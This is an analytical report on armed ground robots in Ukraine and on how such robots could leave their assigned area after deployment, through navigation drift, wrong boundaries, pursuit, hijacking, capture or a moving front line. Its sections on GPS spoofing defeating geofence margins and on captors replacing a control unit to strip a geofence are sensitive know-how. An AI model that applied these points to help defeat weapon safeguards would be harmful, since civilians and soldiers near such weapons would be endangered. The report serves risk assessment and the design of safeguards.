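# Autonomous armed ground robots and the risk of losing control of them after deployment

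## What are armed ground robots, and how much do they do without a human?

An armed ground robot is an uncrewed land vehicle that carries a weapon, such as a machine gun, a grenade launcher, or explosives that destroy the vehicle along with its target. The military term, unmanned ground vehicle (UGV), also covers the far more numerous unarmed vehicles that carry supplies and wounded soldiers. French inventors built explosive "land torpedoes" as early as 1915. In the 1930s the Soviet Union built the Teletank, a small tank armed with a machine gun and steered by radio by a crew in another tank, and used it against Finland in the Winter War of 1939–40. From 1942 the German army had the Goliath, a tracked vehicle carrying 60 kg of explosives that an operator guided through a cable. It was slow, expensive and poorly protected, and few people considered it a success.

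The war in Ukraine has made such vehicles ordinary equipment. Small aerial drones attack almost anything that moves in a belt near the front. *Ukraine's Robot Army Is Now Running 7,000 Missions a Month* (Kabachynskyi, 2026) puts the belt's depth at 10 to 20 km. Trucks often cannot cross it, so Ukrainian brigades send robots instead. Most of these carry ammunition, food and water, and some carry weapons. In October 2026 a Ukrainian regiment reported that one of its supply robots had driven most of a 20 km route with nobody steering. An armed vehicle like that might go somewhere its commanders never meant it to go, perhaps out of reach of anyone who could stop it. The seriousness of that problem depends first on how much these machines do without a human, and labels such as "autonomous", "AI-enabled" and "killer robot" are a poor guide to that.

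### The parts of the machine

The Droid TW-12.7, made by the Ukrainian company DevDroid, is a good example of a ground robot armed with a gun. According to *Droid TW-12.7*, a catalogue page from the arms exporter Spetstechnoexport, it runs on tracks at up to 7 km/h, a slow jog, and has a range of up to 25 km. Its turret carries a 12.7 mm Browning M2 heavy machine gun, accurate out to 1 km. The operator works from a control station up to 5 km away. The basic version connects to the station by ordinary radio, and buyers can add a mesh network (several radios that relay the signal between them), a mobile-phone connection or a satellite link.

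The chassis and weapon of an armed ground robot are often sold separately by different firms. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Developers Presented New Zmiy Droid Combat Ground Drone* describes a robot that combines a Rovertech chassis with a DevDroid gun module. It has a silent electric motor, a range of up to 50 km, and enough armour to survive anti-personnel mines and several hits from small attack drones. The Ukrainian firm Tencore makes the Termit, a transport vehicle that can be fitted with a 40 mm grenade launcher or either of two machine guns. In *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in “small numbers” in combat roles* (Rozouvan, 2026), a company founder says that Ukrainian soldiers sometimes fit their own weapon stations, and that the company finds out from videos. Because a supply robot can be armed in a workshop near the front, delivery figures for a chassis are a poor guide to how many armed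 robots are in use.

Some armed ground robots carry explosives instead of a turret. Deccan Herald describes an assault in the Kharkiv region in the summer of 2025 in which small green wagons each carried 66 pounds (30 kg) of explosives. In February 2026, a larger group of robots attacked a school in Kupiansk that Russian soldiers were using to store ammunition. One robot fired rockets to drive the soldiers from the windows, then two others drove up to or into the building and blew up. One of the explosive loads in that attack weighed more than 500 pounds. The drivers controlled the robots from a city far from the front, using relays to receive video and send commands.

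The operator sees through the robot's cameras, some of them thermal, and software increasingly helps monitor the video. DevDroid trained a detection system on combat footage. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian DevDroid Deploys AI-Driven Target Detection for UGV Platforms* describes one mode that alerts the operator to any movement in view and another that looks specifically for people. Software also helps with aiming. The exporter's catalogue lists this feature as "AI-assisted automatic targeting", which could mean anything from keeping the gun on a moving vehicle to choosing whom to shoot. Accounts from people who use these robots suggest that it is closer to keeping the gun on a target.

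### Driving and shooting

People use the word "autonomous" for two different jobs, navigation and targeting, and mix them up. Autonomous navigation means driving a route without an operator steering, whether or not a person decides when to fire. Autonomous targeting means identifying, selecting and attacking a target without an operator intervening. The level of autonomy in each job can vary separately, from a person doing everything to a person doing nothing.

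| | Driving | Shooting |
|---|---|---|
| Remote control | An operator steers the whole way by camera | An operator finds the target, aims and fires |
| Supervised operation | Software steers; an operator watches and can take over | Software finds or tracks targets; an operator approves each shot, or can stop it |
| Full autonomy | Software steers and nobody watches | Software identifies, selects and attacks with no operator intervening |

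The same machine can belong in different rows of the two columns, and headlines rarely make clear which column they are about. For example, the OECD's *Ukraine Deploys AI-Enabled Robotic Assault on Kinburn Spit* (2026), an entry with a machine-written summary in a database of AI incidents, describes a naval drone that put an armed ground robot ashore on Russian-held land in July 2026. The robot then fired at targets. According to the summary, "AI-enabled" referred to the naval drone, and a person operated the ground robot remotely.

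People still drive most of these robots by remote control and fire the guns on them. The most direct evidence is a Reuters dispatch of 14 September 2026, reprinted in The Jerusalem Post as *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*. The reporters watched operators in a command centre use handheld controllers to spray a tree line with a robot's machine gun. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site summarising a BBC report from March, says a human operator authorises every use of lethal force by Ukraine's armed ground robots. An officer of the 33rd Brigade said this is because a robot can pick out the wrong person or attack a civilian. The Decoder, summarising a report by the think tank CSIS, also says humans make all attack decisions. Even the machine-gun robot that held a position for 45 days in late 2025 was remotely controlled, according to the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine’s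 robot army will be crucial in 2026*.

The DroneXL and Decoder pieces are second-hand and rely on accounts from officers, who have a strong incentive to describe their weapons as under control. Still, the accounts are consistent with one another and with what Reuters saw.

Autonomy has advanced further in driving. The best-documented case comes from the "Lava" regiment, an uncrewed-systems unit of Ukraine's National Guard. Censor.NET's *93% of route without operator* reports the regiment's claim that a supply robot drove itself for 93% of a 20 km route under combat conditions and that an operator drove the remaining 1.4 km. ZAXID.NET's *Полк «Лава» вперше випробував наземного робота зі ШІ в бойових умовах* dates the announcement to 28 October 2026.

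Another robot first drives the route and scans it with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, and software builds a three-dimensional model from the scan. The supply robot then follows the route through that model. Its cameras detect the road, the verges and any obstacles, and software from the developer Apex AI steers it based on what they detect. The operator can change the route or set the speed for a stretch. Andrii Kopach, who commands the regiment's ground-robot battalion, said that the operator "stops being a driver and becomes a dispatcher", and that one dispatcher should eventually manage several robots.

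This is supervised driving in the table's terms. It was also an unarmed delivery along a road that another machine had just mapped, which is much easier than crossing unfamiliar ground. Neither account explains why the operator took over for those 1.4 km. One successful run, reported by the unit that helped test the software, is not enough to establish a failure rate. The regiment's own numbers contradict two retellings, UA.News' November article *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026) and UNIAN's *The world's first unmanned combat mission*, which both report that the robot covered nearly 20 km without human intervention.

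Even so, the move toward more autonomy is clear enough. The regiment wants to use self-driving robots to evacuate the wounded and then for combat tasks, and Kopach counts it as an advantage that they depend less on a continuous link such as Starlink, the satellite internet service. DroneXL reports that DevDroid has a longer-term plan for a robot that would travel to a set location on its own, fire if enemy soldiers advanced, and drive home after a set time. That robot would be at or near the bottom row in both columns. The army may not want it, though. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, has said that the goal is effectiveness on the battlefield, not 100% autonomy.

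### Which of these machines is a "lethal autonomous weapon"?

Diplomats use the term lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) and have been trying to agree on what it covers. They negotiate under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose 128 states parties decide by consensus. The talks take place in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS, whose latest draft is the *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December. Agreement on any part of the draft is provisional until the whole text is agreed.

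The draft characterises a LAWS as one or more weapons integrated with other technology so that the system can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator" during those tasks. A system counts even if a human set the parameters of the target beforehand, and even if its users can employ it without killing anyone, for instance to destroy objects. The experts may still change the wording or exclude certain types of system.

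A gun robot that an operator drives and fires remotely, such as the Droid TW-12.7 as Ukrainian units describe it, does not count as an autonomous armed ground robot. Software may alert the operator to a figure in the trees, but a person decides that the figure is a target and fires the gun.

If the robot drives itself 20 km to a crossroads and finds a vehicle there, but cannot fire until an operator gives permission, it also falls outside the characterisation. The operator's permission is an intervention in engaging the target. The long drive makes no difference, because movement is not part of the characterisation.

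A robot that drives itself to a crossroads and then finds, selects and shoots at vehicles with no operator involved is a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS). This is true even if an officer limited it in advance to armoured vehicles, or if every vehicle it hits turns out to be empty.

Real machines will be harder to classify than these. The draft's wording covers what a system *can* do, so a robot with an automatic firing mode might count even if its unit keeps that mode switched off. An operator who watches and could veto a shot, but never does, arguably has not intervened. An explosive robot that drives itself to a point on a map and blows up there seems not to be a LAWS, because a person chose the point and the machine identified nothing. But driving there is part of the attack, so a navigation error could make it attack the wrong place. The draft does not settle any of these cases,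 and the experts can still change it.

The second example matters most for the risk of a weapon leaving its area. A robot with a loaded gun and self-driving software could drive far from where its commanders wanted it without ever being a LAWS, so the draft's proposed limits on the area and duration of LAWS use would not apply to it.

### What the Ukrainian numbers count

Most of the figures in circulation come from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) reported on 6 November that the ministry counted 7,511 ground-robot missions in January 2026 and 31,398 in October. Слово и дело's *ВСУ впервые провели более 30 тысяч миссий с помощью НРК* (2026) gives the full series, which rises every month and totals about 171,000 missions over the ten months. These are logistics and evacuation missions, which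 carry supplies forward or bring wounded soldiers back. The ministry's figures count trips rather than vehicles, and one robot can make many trips. The Lowy Institute mentions one Termit that made 18 sorties in a month.

Ukrainian forces count missions through DELTA, their digital battle-management system. A unit plans and logs each mission, someone verifies the result, and the unit earns points that it can spend on more equipment. According to the Kyiv Independent, units earn these points for successful missions. But robots often don't arrive. The Lowy Institute reports that one Ukrainian officer described four failures in five under some conditions, because of Russian drones and rough ground. If the count excludes failed missions, it leaves out those in which a robot might have gone astray.

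Some of the growth may also come from wider reporting, since reporting through DELTA was new at the start of the series. ArmyInform's *DELTA expands* (2026) reports that 82 units joined in two weeks of December 2025. By June 2026, according to Ukrinform's *Ground-based robotic systems carry out more than 50,000 logistics, evacuation missions*, the number of units reporting robot missions had risen from 117 to 230 in five months, a factor of just under 2. Monthly missions rose by a factor of about 1.9, from 7,511 in January to 14,059 in May, so the increase came from more units reporting, not from more missions per unit. Some of these units had presumably just received their first robots. Others may already have had robots and begun logging missions once they could earn points for them. These figures don't distinguish between the two cases, and they don't explain the growth after May, when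 the monthly count more than doubled.

There is almost certainly no separate count of armed missions, although some press reports appear to give one. Deccan Herald, citing the ministry, reported that in March 2026 the army carried out more than 9,000 missions with robots that had "explosives, machine guns or other weapons like rockets" on board, up from 2,900 in November 2025. Those figures are the ministry's totals for all missions. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 9,000 frontline missions in March* (2026) gives the same two numbers for "combat and logistical missions" together. In September the ministry's *Robots at work* (2026) listed the March figure, 9,072, as logistics and evacuation only. President Zelenskyy's figure of "more than 20,000 combat missions" in the first three months of the year, which UNIAN repeats, probably also covers missions of all kinds, since the ministry's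 total for that quarter was just under 24,500.

Because the ministry changed its label, it is unclear whether the series includes a few armed missions, so any estimate of the armed share is rough. The Kyiv Independent describes the vast majority of missions as simple logistics runs. Roman Tkachenko, a co-founder of Tencore, told Rozouvan in July 2026 that "a very small number" of the company's robots were in combat roles compared with logistics, but that combat missions were increasing from month to month.

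A much larger figure has circulated since March, when the manufacturer Tencore forecast demand for about 40,000 ground robots in 2026, 10 to 15% of them armed. DroneXL calculated from this that 4,000 to 6,000 armed robots would enter service within the year. The calculation relies on a sales forecast and a guess about the share that would be armed. By July, Tencore had delivered just over 4,000 robots of all kinds, over a period it would not disclose.

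The most ambitious target belongs to the Third Army Corps, one of Ukraine's leading formations, which according to Reuters wants to replace around a third of its front-line troops with ground robots by the end of 2026. Its commander, Andrii Biletskyi, described this as his target for the corps this year in remarks to students quoted in Новини.LIVE's *Замена пехоты на роботов*. He added that robots might eventually replace up to half of the infantry, but not all of it. The Lowy Institute reports him suggesting up to 80% in the future, so his longer-range estimate seems to vary. The corps has not reported reaching its 2026 target. Reaching it would not mean replacing every withdrawn soldier with an armed robot, since some of the work at the front consists of carrying things. Robots still cannot clear a building or a trench as infantry can. According to RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian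 Position in Ukraine* (2026), they are likely to have their greatest effect in supporting roles for the foreseeable future.

Russia also has armed ground robots, but less is known about them. DroneXL names the Kuryer, which can carry a heavy machine gun or a flamethrower, and the Lyagushka ("Frog"), which carries explosives. It reports that the Kuryer can "operate autonomously for five hours", which may only mean that it runs for five hours on one charge. Ryan (2026), a survey of robotic ground combat, adds that Russian forces have used old tanks as remote-controlled bombs. The Lowy Institute mentions a swarm concept called Roy and a combat platform called Cultivator, both apparently at an early stage. DevDroid's chief executive, Yuriy Poritsky, says that Russian and Ukrainian robots have already fought each other with no people present, though operators on both sides could have been controlling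 them from kilometres away.

### Straying, migration and recall

A robot's intended area is the bounded place where its commander means it to operate, such as a stretch of road or the near side of a river. Straying means that a single robot leaves its intended area, for any reason and for any length of time. Both remotely driven and self-driving robots can stray.

Migration means that armed robots end up operating long-term in places where the people who deployed them did not intend them to be. A robot that misses a turn and runs out of battery in a field two kilometres away has strayed but hasn't migrated, because it is no longer operating. Its loaded weapon is still a danger to anyone who finds it.

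Recall is an order to a deployed robot to stop its mission and return. It requires a person to send the order, a link to carry it, and a robot that can still act on it. A robot programmed to turn back when the link fails, or when a timer runs out as in DevDroid's plan, may well return, but this isn't recall because nobody ordered it. If the robot takes the wrong route back, people may be unable to recall it.

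## How could a robot leave the area it was sent to?

A remotely controlled robot stays in its area because its driver watches the video, looks at a map and steers accordingly. A robot driven by software relies on an estimate of its position and a boundary stored in its memory, and it can leave its area if either is wrong. It can also end up outside when both are correct, for instance because it follows a target across the boundary or because the boundary itself moves.

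### How a robot estimates its position

A robot can find its position with a satellite navigation receiver, which calculates it from the signals of several satellites, usually those of the American Global Positioning System (GPS). The National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) describes horizontal errors of 3 to 5 m as common. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020), a security study of self-driving cars, reports that corrections from ground stations can reduce these to centimetres. The errors don't grow as the robot drives, so a robot with a good, genuine signal should rarely have trouble finding its boundary. But trees and buildings block the signal, and armies jam it.

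Without a satellite signal, the robot estimates its position by dead reckoning. Sensors count wheel or track rotations to measure distance, and an inertial measurement unit (a set of gyroscopes and accelerometers) measures changes in direction and speed. The software adds each measured movement to the last estimated position, so every error carries over into later estimates. Even a one-degree error in heading puts the robot about 17 m to one side for every kilometre it drives.

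How fast the position error grows depends on the sensors and the ground. In *Wheel-INS* (2019), an inertial unit on a robot's wheel kept the error below 1.8% of the distance travelled. *Wheel-INS2* (2020), a follow-up that used two or three units, reports 0.69 to 0.82%. The reference system behind *Odyssey* (2025), a collection of driving data from a car, drifted by 0.067%, or about 30 cm over stretches averaging 450 m without satellite signals.

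Robots have much more trouble tracking their position on rough ground. *FoMo* (2026) tested an unarmed ground robot on the same forest roads in Quebec in different seasons. The position it estimated from its wheels and inertial sensors drifted by 3.4% of the distance driven on the best day and 15.3% on the worst, averaged over stretches of 100 to 800 m, mainly because the wheels slipped. Tracked robots such as the Droid TW-12.7 probably do no better, because they turn by skidding.

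A brief loss of satellite signal has little effect on a robot's estimate of its position, but a long one can cause a large error. In the simulation in *Autonomous Agricultural Tractor* (2026), a tractor's position estimate was 2.46 m off after 20 seconds without satellites. *Route-Constrained Robust Fusion Estimation for MEMS/GNSS Integrated Navigation of Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used data from a road car in a long tunnel, where dead reckoning put the car as much as 386.3 m from its planned route.

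Software can compare each camera or lidar view with the previous one to estimate how far the robot has moved, but this is still a form of dead reckoning, so the estimate drifts. *A Robust Approach for LiDAR-Inertial Odometry Without Sensor-Specific Modeling* (2025) compares four lidar programs on recordings from a car. On a 20 km forest drive, their errors ranged from 50 to 178 m. On a 52 km rural drive, one program failed and the other three were off by 715 to 1,460 m. Radar can also be used this way in principle, but *Pushing Radar Odometry Beyond the Pavement* (2026) reports that two leading methods coped with flat ground but performed much worse in ravines and off the trail.

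Software can also match the robot's view against a stored map to remove drift that has already built up. The "Lava" regiment's supply robot navigates by such a map. *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (2025) describes a test in which researchers deliberately gave a drone a starting position 32 m from the true one. By the end of the flight, the drone had corrected the error by matching the terrain below to a stored height map.

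Maps go out of date, though. *FoMo* tested a lidar map of forest roads that was made in January, when there were high snowbanks on both sides, on a drive in October, when the snowbanks were gone. The lidar estimate drifted by 46.5%, while plain dead reckoning drifted by 3.7% on the same drive, so using the old map was far worse than using no map. A camera-based program drifted by only 0.9% on that drive, but on a November night it produced too short a track to score. The Lava regiment's fresh scan avoids much of this problem, but shelling could still change the road between the scan and the delivery.

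Cui and colleagues tried a cheaper correction that needs no extra sensors. Their software compares the shape of the path just driven with the shape of the planned route and shifts the estimated position to fit. In the long tunnel, this cut the largest deviation from 386.3 m to 22.7 m, but they measured deviation from the route, not from the car's true position. The method also assumes that the vehicle is on its route, so it is poorly suited to detecting that the vehicle has left. If a robot took the wrong one of two parallel tracks, the software might shift its estimated position onto the right one. The method rejects matches whose direction or shape disagrees, which should catch an obvious wrong turn, but the researchers concede that it may be less reliable on long straight roads, in parallel tunnels and at intersections.

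Most systems combine several of these sources with a Kalman filter, an algorithm that weighs each one by its uncertainty. For a single coordinate, it works like this:

$$\text{new estimate} = \text{prediction} + K \times (\text{reading} - \text{prediction}), \qquad K = \frac{P}{P+R}$$

The prediction comes from dead reckoning, and the reading comes from a sensor such as a satellite receiver. $P$ and $R$ are their variances, the squares of their standard errors. If the prediction has a standard error of 1 m and the reading 5 m, $K$ is 1/26, and the estimate moves only 4% of the way towards the reading. If the prediction's standard error has grown to 50 m, $K$ is 0.99, and the estimate moves 99% of the way. This weighting is sensible as long as the reading is genuine.

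Combining positioning methods helps less where all of them are weak. Young and Kott (2016), in *A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots*, consider small robots guarding a building, where satellite, inertial and landmark methods all have difficulty. They suggest having the robots help one another work out where they are.

### What a geofence does with the estimate

A geofence is a boundary stored in software. The software repeatedly compares the robot's estimated position with the boundary, and stops the robot or turns it around when the estimate reaches the boundary. The software does not have the robot's true position, so the geofence can only be as accurate as the estimate.

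A robot that drives 20 km without satellite navigation and accumulates an error of 1% of the distance travelled will end up with a position estimate that is 200 m off. The 1% is a round number, but it is about right for a vehicle on a road. The four lidar programs had errors of 0.25 to 0.9% on their 20 km forest drive. On the 52 km drive the error was 1.4 to 2.8%, which suggests that a fixed percentage can understate the error on long trips. For a robot that relies on its wheels in a forest, 1% is too low. The error on *FoMo*'s best day was 3.4%, which would be 680 m after 20 km, although extrapolating from such short distances gives only a rough estimate.

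The usual answer is a safety margin: the robot halts some way short of the boundary. Suppose that the estimate has a standard error of 50 m, which means that it is within 50 m of the truth about two-thirds of the time, and that the robot halts when the estimate is 150 m short of the line. The robot is then over the line only if the error exceeds 150 m in the unlucky direction. If errors follow a normal distribution, whose cumulative probability is $\Phi$, the chance is

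$$1-\Phi\left(\frac{150}{50}\right) = 1-\Phi(3) \approx 0.0013$$

or about 0.13%, roughly one halt in 740. If each of the 31,398 robot missions that Ukraine counted in October 2026 had ended in such a halt, about 42 robots would have been over the line, and three-quarters of those by less than 20 m. That would be a tolerable record for most purposes.

It depends entirely on the 50 m, however. The next table keeps the same assumptions and changes only the standard error.

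| Standard error of the estimate | Chance of being over the line with a 150 m margin | Margin needed to keep the chance at 0.13% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 0.13% | 150 m |
| 100 m | 6.7% | 300 m |
| 200 m | 23% | 600 m |

The bottom row shows the case where the robot's standard error is 1% of distance and it has driven 20 km since its last good satellite reading. A fixed margin that looks very safe at the start of the trip fails nearly a quarter of the time at the end. The margin therefore has to grow with the distance driven, which quickly leaves the robot less usable ground. A 600 m margin on each side leaves no room in a strip of land 1 km wide.

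The normal distribution also understates the chance of very large errors, because navigation software sometimes fails completely, as the lidar program with the January map did. The 0.13% is therefore best read as the chance of crossing the line when everything is working.

### Why spoofing defeats the margin

Jamming drowns out the satellite signal, so the robot has to estimate its position from its own movement (dead reckoning), and its error grows. However, the receiver can detect that the signal is gone, so the software can keep the robot farther from the boundary or stop it. According to UNIAN, Danylo Tsvok, the head of Ukraine's defence AI centre, regards the ability to work under intense electronic warfare as key to the competition with Russia. The Atlantic Council describes ground robots as harder to jam than aerial drones, but does not distinguish between jamming the control link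 and jamming satellite navigation.

Spoofing is worse, because the receiver goes on reporting a position and the position is false. Suppose that false signals make the robot in the example appear $b$ metres further from the boundary than it really is. The software still reports a standard error of 50 m and still halts the robot when the estimate is 150 m short of the line, but the chance that it is over the line is now

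$$1-\Phi\left(\frac{150-b}{50}\right)$$

The chance that the robot ends up outside the boundary is 0.13% without spoofing, as before. It rises to 50% if spoofing shifts the robot's measured position by 150 m, and to 99.87% if the shift is 300 m, though the robot's own log then shows a correct halt inside the boundary. A wider margin would help only until the enemy chose a larger shift. The calculation assumes that errors scatter at random around the true position, but a spoofer chooses their size and direction.

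Civilian GPS signals carry no authentication, which leaves receivers open to spoofing. Shen and colleagues cite an investigation that identified 9,883 spoofing events affecting 1,311 civilian vessels in Russia since 2016. A ground robot's receiver could face the same kind of interference.

Some forms of GPS spoofing are harder to detect than others. *Infrastructure-enabled GPS Spoofing Detection and Correction* (2022) distinguishes a constant offset from a gradual drift. An offset that begins suddenly should appear as a jump in position that the movement of the wheels cannot explain, while a gradual drift can look like ordinary disagreement between sensors. The standard defence, which *Cybersecurity for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) recommends, is to compare the satellite position with data from inertial sensors, cameras and lidar.

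Shen and colleagues tested how well that defence works, using software that Baidu, a Chinese technology company, had developed for self-driving cars. The defence usually worked. In 71% of cases in a recorded drive, even the strongest spoofing they considered moved the software's estimate of the car's position by less than 50 cm. But in a few cases, when the estimate was already unusually uncertain, the error grew exponentially until the software gave the false satellite position priority and rejected the other sensors.

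The researchers worked on cars with software that is now several years old, and they were trying to push a car out of its lane, which takes a shift of a metre or two. Getting a robot past a 150 m margin takes a far larger shift. But once a filter starts rejecting its accurate sensors, it can no longer detect the shift, so even a wide margin gives little reassurance.

### Position error

A robot can leave its assigned area because of ordinary drift in its position estimate, an outdated map or an enemy's false signal. The main warning is disagreement among its sensors. The position estimate may also jump when satellite reception returns, or the operator may notice that a road bends in the video but runs straight on the map.

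The National Research Council wrote that an armed robot must "detect when its navigation position is in error". Satellite receivers could do this in 2002 by checking whether the signals from individual satellites were valid. The council wrote that engineers still had to develop a method for other kinds of navigation. It also wanted the army to decide in advance how large an error it would tolerate and what a lost robot should do.

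A geofence could halt the robot as soon as the possible error in its estimated position exceeds the safety margin. The robot would then stand in the open with a loaded weapon, perhaps many kilometres from its unit, even though the actual error might be small. Commanders under pressure to deliver ammunition would be tempted to allow a larger error before the robot stops.

### A wrong or outdated boundary

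Someone has to enter the boundary and may enter it incorrectly. An error of 0.01 degrees in one corner's latitude moves that corner by 1.1 km, more than any of the margins above. A unit might also load last week's file, or draw the boundary correctly from an order that has since changed.

If the boundary itself is wrong, the robot's onboard systems will not detect the mistake, because its position is correct and it is obeying the boundary it was given. Scharre (2016) observes in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that autonomous systems do exactly what they are programmed to do, whether or not it suits the situation. The first sign of the mistake will probably be another unit's report of a robot where none should be.

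Most of the safeguards are clerical checks. A second person can compare the stored boundary with the current order, the operator's screen can show it on the map before departure, and the file can carry an expiry date after which the robot will not start. These checks take little effort, and they matter more as fleets grow, since one bad file could be loaded into every robot in a battalion. Scharre warns of the same problem with autonomous weapons that attack the wrong targets, where a flaw in one may be present in all others of its type, so that many fail together.

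### Pursuit of a target across the line

A robot may follow retreating soldiers out of its area, depending on which instruction its designers gave priority. If the geofence overrides the tracking software, the robot stops at the edge. If crossing the edge only triggers a warning, or if the commander has allowed pursuit, it keeps going. At its top speed of 7 km/h, the Droid would be more than a kilometre outside the area after ten minutes.

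A robot could follow a target out of its assigned area if the software that tracks the target also steers, which makes keeping the robot inside the boundary a design problem. This is mostly hypothetical for today's Ukrainian robots, because people steer most of them and choose their targets. A remote operator can also drive a robot across a boundary during a fight, but that is an old problem of military discipline.

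A robot that leaves its area in pursuit of a target is at least easy to see. Its position estimate is accurate, so a supervisor watching its track can see it approach and cross the boundary, and has time to intervene. The obvious safeguard is a geofence that the targeting software cannot override. But the Droid's machine gun is accurate out to 1 km, so a robot that stops at the edge of its area can still hit someone well beyond it unless its software also restricts where the gun may point.

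### Hostile takeover

An enemy who gained the ability to send a robot commands, or to alter its software, could drive it out of its area or change the area. Scharre lists hacking among the causes of lost control, along with malfunctions, human error and changes in the environment. (A robot whose own software worked against its operators would be a different problem, with no intruder.)

The main sign that a robot has been hijacked is movement that nobody on its own side ordered. This may be hard to spot, because an intruder who controls the robot might also control what it reports. A lost link is weak evidence of hijacking. In Antena 3's *Ucraina pregătește 25.000 de roboți de luptă pe front*, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister says that terrain often blocks the signal, and that a robot that loses its control channel either stops or becomes "uncontrollable". A unit that treated every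 lost link as a hijacking would constantly raise false alarms.

The first defence against unauthorised control is to encrypt and authenticate commands. A second is to store some limits, such as the outer boundary, in a part of the robot that no radio message can change. The rightful operator then cannot change the boundary by radio either, which is a problem if the front moves while the robot is deployed.

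### Capture and reuse

Taking a robot by hand is much simpler. Robots get stuck, lose a track or run out of battery, and then anyone nearby can walk up to them. In November 2026, two passing cyclists helped recover a Ukrainian combat robot near the Russian border by hauling it out of the mud with a rope (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukrainian combat robot gets stuck in mud near Russian border*). Soldiers from the other side could have taken it the same way.

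Assaults leave robots even closer to the enemy. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) describes an attack that Russian drones defeated. Russian troops would have found it easier than Ukrainian troops to collect any of the 28 robots that stopped without being destroyed.

Captors with a workshop could remove a robot's geofence without breaking its security. These robots are modular, so a mechanic could replace the control unit that holds the geofence. The robot would then work properly for its new owners, inside an area they chose.

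The unit that sent the robot might lose its signal in a place the enemy can reach, and learn nothing more until somebody recognises the machine. The unit can try to recover or destroy the robot, and designers can make the electronics erase themselves or require a code before the gun fires. These measures make a captured robot less useful, but someone could still unbolt a Browning machine gun and mount it on something else.

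### A front line or ceasefire line that moves

A robot can end up outside its intended area without moving. Suppose it is guarding a crossroads when its own side withdraws, or when negotiators agree on a ceasefire line that runs behind it. Its position estimate is accurate and it is inside the boundary stored in its memory, but that boundary no longer matches what its commanders want.

Scharre defines a loss of effective control as a situation in which a system no longer behaves as its human operator intends. By that definition, an operator can lose control of a robot when the operator's intentions change and the robot's behavior does not. For example, if the two sides sign a ceasefire, an armed robot that continues to guard a crossroads as ordered may violate it.

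The commander can detect this from a desk by comparing the new line with each robot's last known position. The comparison requires an up-to-date register of positions, which each unit must hand over to the unit that relieves it. The robot then needs a new boundary or an order to leave, and both require a working communications link. Alternatively, the robot can be set to disarm or withdraw if it receives no renewal before its permission expires.

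Frequent maintenance visits also help, because they let a unit change a robot's instructions in person. The gun robot that held a Ukrainian position for 45 days was serviced and reloaded every 48 hours, which gave its unit more than twenty chances to do so. A unit would have far fewer chances with a robot that could go for weeks without service.

### Which routes need a malfunction, and which could lead to migration

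A position error is harder to classify than the other ways a robot could leave its area, because it may or may not be a malfunction. A broken sensor is a malfunction. But if the position estimate drifts by the 1% given in its specification and the margin was too small, every component has worked as designed, and the mistake was made by whoever set the margin.

| Route | Does something have to fail? | Likely result |
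|---|---|---|
| Position error | Sometimes: a broken sensor or a spoofed receiver, but ordinary drift is enough | Straying |
| Wrong or outdated boundary | No, the robot obeys the boundary it has | Straying; migration if nobody notices and crews keep servicing the robots |
| Pursuit | No, if the design or the orders let the target take priority | Straying |
| Hostile takeover | Yes, the protection of the robot's commands or software | Straying; migration if the intruder can also service the robot |
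| Capture and reuse | No | Migration |
| Moving line | No | Straying; migration if the robot keeps operating under its old orders |

Migration means that a robot leaves its area and keeps operating elsewhere, which requires power, ammunition and repairs. A robot that drifts off course or chases a target out of its area gets none of these there, so it should stop before long. To keep operating, it needs people to maintain it. These could be captors, or the robot's own crew, who keep charging and reloading it because their map shows an outdated boundary.

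In most of the likeliest ways for a robot to leave its area, the robot is working properly. Better sensors and more testing would reduce position errors, but a robot that has the wrong boundary or has changed hands still passes every navigation test. To find such robots, an army would have to keep track of where each robot is, which boundary it has been given and who is servicing it.

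## How far could a robot go, and how long would it stay dangerous?

A robot that leaves its operating area keeps moving until its battery runs out, terrain blocks it, a part breaks or somebody destroys it. A robot armed with a gun can also run out of ammunition. These limits apply whatever went wrong with the navigation. The battery limit is the easiest to quantify because manufacturers publish ranges.

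### How far one charge goes

The Ukrainian company Air3F makes the Varkhan, a four-wheeled electric cargo robot. It carries no weapon, so it is only a stand-in for an armed robot of similar size. LB.ua's *Міноборони кодифікувало логістичний НРК Varkhan* (2026) gives the developers' figures: a top speed of 20 km/h, and a range of 37 km off-road with a full 300 kg load or 50 km empty. If the robot could drive that far in any direction, the area within reach would be

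$$\pi \times 37^2 \approx 4{,}300 \text{ km}^2 \text{ loaded}, \qquad \pi \times 50^2 \approx 7{,}850 \text{ km}^2 \text{ empty.}$$

The loaded trip would take less than two hours at top speed, so a unit that loses contact with the robot has little time to find it. The unit would have to search about 310 square km after half an hour and about 1,260 square km after an hour. The Droid TW-12.7, which does carry a gun, is slower and has a shorter range. Its 25 km range covers an area of 1,960 square km, and it would need more than three and a half hours to reach the edge.

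Published range figures may be unreliable. When Air3F first showed the Varkhan, dev.ua's *Ukrainian engineers presented the VARKHAN ground drone* reported a range of up to 20 km and three hours of operation. By March 2026, Militarnyi's *Air3F Presents VARKHAN Unmanned Ground Vehicle With 200 kg Payload* put the figures at 40 km and seven hours. The current claim is 50 km and 72 hours. The company may have fitted bigger batteries, but 72 hours cannot be driving time, since the robot would then average only 0.7 km/h. The figure probably includes long stationary periods or battery changes. RBC-Ukraine's *Військо поповнилося НРК Varkhan* mentions battery packs that crews can swap quickly.

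A robot will also seldom have a full battery when it strays. A Varkhan that carries 300 kg for 20 km and then unloads has used 54% of its charge. The remaining charge would take it another 23 km without a load, which cuts the area within reach to about 1,660 square km.

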